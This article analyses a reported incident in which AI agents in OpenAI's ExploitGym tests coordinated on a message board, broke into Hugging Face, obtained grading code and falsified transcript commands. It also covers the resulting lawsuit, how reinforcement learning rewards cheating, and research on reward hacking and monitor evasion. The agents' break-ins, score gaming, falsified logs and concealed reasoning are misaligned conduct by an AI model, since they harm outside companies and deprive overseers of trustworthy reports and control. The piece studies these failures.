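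According to the technical report, OpenAI had reported in August that agents' attempts to falsify their transcripts never affected the logs its graders read. That is reassuring about the transcripts, but an agent can also corrupt a score by changing an evaluation's settings or, if it has the grading code, by writing an answer to satisfy the code instead of doing the task. OpenAI would have to replace the grader before trusting later scores from any model that might have learned from the stolen copy.

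### What the scores and the break-in show

The ExploitGym scores from these runs are no longer a good measure of hacking ability. The grader accepted a flag however the agent had obtained it, so an agent could pass by exploiting the flaw or just by computing the flag. The agents also pooled their work, so a pass does not show what one agent could do alone. OpenAI models had previously solved 700 of the 898 tasks between them, or 78%. A score above that would need explaining, though lower scores could be inflated too.

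OpenAI could rescore the runs by reading the transcripts to see which flaw each agent used, which is the check the agents had treated as a risk. But METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained commands that the agents had falsified. The cases it noticed were small, obvious experiments, and it could not rule out subtler ones.

The break-in is better evidence of the agents' ability than their scores are, because they found previously unknown flaws in real, defended systems. It is also evidence about their conduct, whatever they gained from it. If two agents broke into the same server for the same reason and only one found grading code, both would have shown the same willingness to break in, though only the one that found the code would have suspect scores afterward.

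It is harder to judge how far this conduct generalizes. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the lowest number that "tens of thousands" allows, only 3.5% of them attacked Hugging Face. But among 533 agents that had been active on the board before the attack, over 90% quickly joined. Most of these agents had already been looking for a way to cheat, so they were not a representative sample. Still, agents that were stuck and had other agents with them nearly always took part.

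OpenAI's technical report calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very long runs and messages from other agents. In a later test, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. That should reassure an ordinary user, but it is less comforting for a company that runs thousands of agents. A hundredfold drop from 700 would still leave seven, and on July 11 a single agent's discovery drew in hundreds of others.

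The behavior doesn't seem limited to one model. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and about 5% ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The July 19 agents that regained administrator control ran on a third model. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their models hacked real systems during tests before release.

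### California's suit

The agents cannot pay damages or obey a court order, so any legal responsibility falls on people and companies. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public and of knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards, which he calls a public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27.

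Bonta wants court orders, restitution, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. He also wants $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, such as by the number of people misled, but the orders and the profits probably matter more.

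OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with Bonta's office. In August, OpenAI had written that the incident "should never have occurred" and that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

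The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", as Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports. There is a good deal to support this:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, an alert led responders to connect similar activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop.
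- In early July, the agents overloaded the shared service and caused an outage. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem and resumed training.

OpenAI can answer that the agents then used flaws nobody knew about, and that the leaders who handled the outage did not understand the significance of the message board. These points better excuse OpenAI for not foreseeing this particular attack than for not expecting another escape. The choice of target also had a precedent, since agents had used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, but it is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI knew this at the time.

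A ruling for either side would change little about how far to trust the agents. Even if the court found that OpenAI took reasonable care, it would still be true that 700 agents attacked Hugging Face. A finding of recklessness would be stronger evidence about the company's supervision than about what the agents would do under better supervision.

### How training can reward a break-in

OpenAI now has more than a thousand long transcripts of agents solving hard technical problems by forbidden means. A developer might deliberately train another model to imitate such transcripts. In reinforcement learning, a developer can also train on them by accident, because the training program adjusts the model after each batch of attempts, usually before anyone has read the transcripts.

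OpenAI found that this had happened before July. In one training run, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied the software and received a high reward. Such cheating became more common during training that contributed to the research model, and OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to use similar techniques in July.

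Impossible tasks are especially good at teaching a model to cheat. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, and each attempt changes it in proportion to

push = reward for this attempt − average reward for all attempts at the task

A positive push makes the actions in that attempt more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Suppose 99 agents try an impossible task honestly and earn zero, while one cheats.

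| Reward for the cheating attempt | Push on the cheating attempt | Push on each honest attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the grader is fooled) | +0.99 | −0.01 |
| 0 (relabelled as a failure) | 0 | 0 |
| −1 (penalized) | −0.99 | +0.01 |

If honest agents could solve the task half the time, training would reinforce a successful cheat with a strength of only about 0.5. When all the other agents fail, relabelling the cheat as an ordinary failure stops training from rewarding it but doesn't discourage it, because it scores the same as every other attempt. To discourage it, the developer has to penalize the cheat or, better, reward agents for reporting that the task is impossible. OpenAI says it is making wider use of graders that reward such reports.

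### The case for discarding the records

Experiments give developers good reason to keep such records out of training. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on about a thousand examples of harmless cheating, such as gaming the criteria used to judge a short text. GPT-4.1 then gave misaligned answers on unrelated subjects and tried to avoid being shut down. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic got a similar result with reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks where cheating earned reward. In 12% of attempts at a later task, the model tried to sabotage code meant to detect cheating.

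Removing successful cheats from the training data may not stop a model from learning to cheat. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025) describes an experiment in which a model was prompted to cheat, then trained without that prompt on only its honest answers. It still became more likely to cheat, apparently because its reasoning in those answers dwelt on cheating. The July transcripts are full of such reasoning, even from agents that never attacked anyone.

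The transcripts also contain flags, details of the grader and private material from Hugging Face. A model trained on the transcripts could get inflated scores on future versions of the test. Hugging Face and its customers also never agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. OpenAI didn't order the break-in, but its own agents carried it out, so it is not an innocent outsider who came across the material later. Removing the private files would meet this objection, but the reasoning about cheating would remain in the transcripts.

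### The case for keeping them

A company can keep records without training an agent to imitate them. Investigators need the records to work out why the agents behaved as they did, and deleting them during a lawsuit could be destroying evidence. METR has urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and trace how training produced the motives behind them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

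They can also be used to train monitors, the separate models that watch agents for misconduct. A monitor that has seen agents justify a break-in should be better at recognizing the next one, but it might also learn details specific to July. For example, the agents began their messages with "zz" so that the messages would appear first in a list. A monitor that had learned to look for "zz" would miss agents that used a different convention.

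Training the agents on relabelled records is riskier. If the penalty depends on what an agent writes in its reasoning, the agent may learn to leave out whatever is penalized. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* that a model penalized for openly planning to cheat still cheated but hid its intentions. A penalty based on the agent's actions is safer in this respect, although July's falsified commands show that a record of actions can also be wrong.

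Another way to use the records is inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that this reduced the broader misalignment by 75–90%, and Anthropic said it had begun using the method on Claude. But the model still learned to cheat, which may be tolerable when it writes a lazy program but hardly when it breaks into another company's systems.

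### What OpenAI did

OpenAI kept the records but withdrew the research model. By July 23 it had shut down nearly all work involving the model's family and locked away the weights, and on July 25 it stopped training and running the model and its derivatives. This resembles the deletion orders in privacy cases, except that OpenAI acted for safety reasons and kept a copy.

It then reviewed millions of past training and evaluation runs, and used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors for similar behavior. It also says it is strengthening the filters that remove AI-written text that could teach misaligned behavior, and testing models that serve as teachers for distillation. It has not said publicly whether it will train any agent on the July transcripts. METR did not investigate whether the research model would eventually have produced training data for models the public uses.

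OpenAI's main evidence for its improved monitoring is that the current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved the monitors with hindsight from this same incident, so the result is a little like a model's score on test questions it has already seen. The July 19 runs could be a somewhat fairer test if OpenAI kept them out of the monitors' training, since some of those agents ran on a different model. But the July 19 agents had also picked up material that the earlier agents left behind, so a monitor might recognize the old tools without being any better at spotting new ones.
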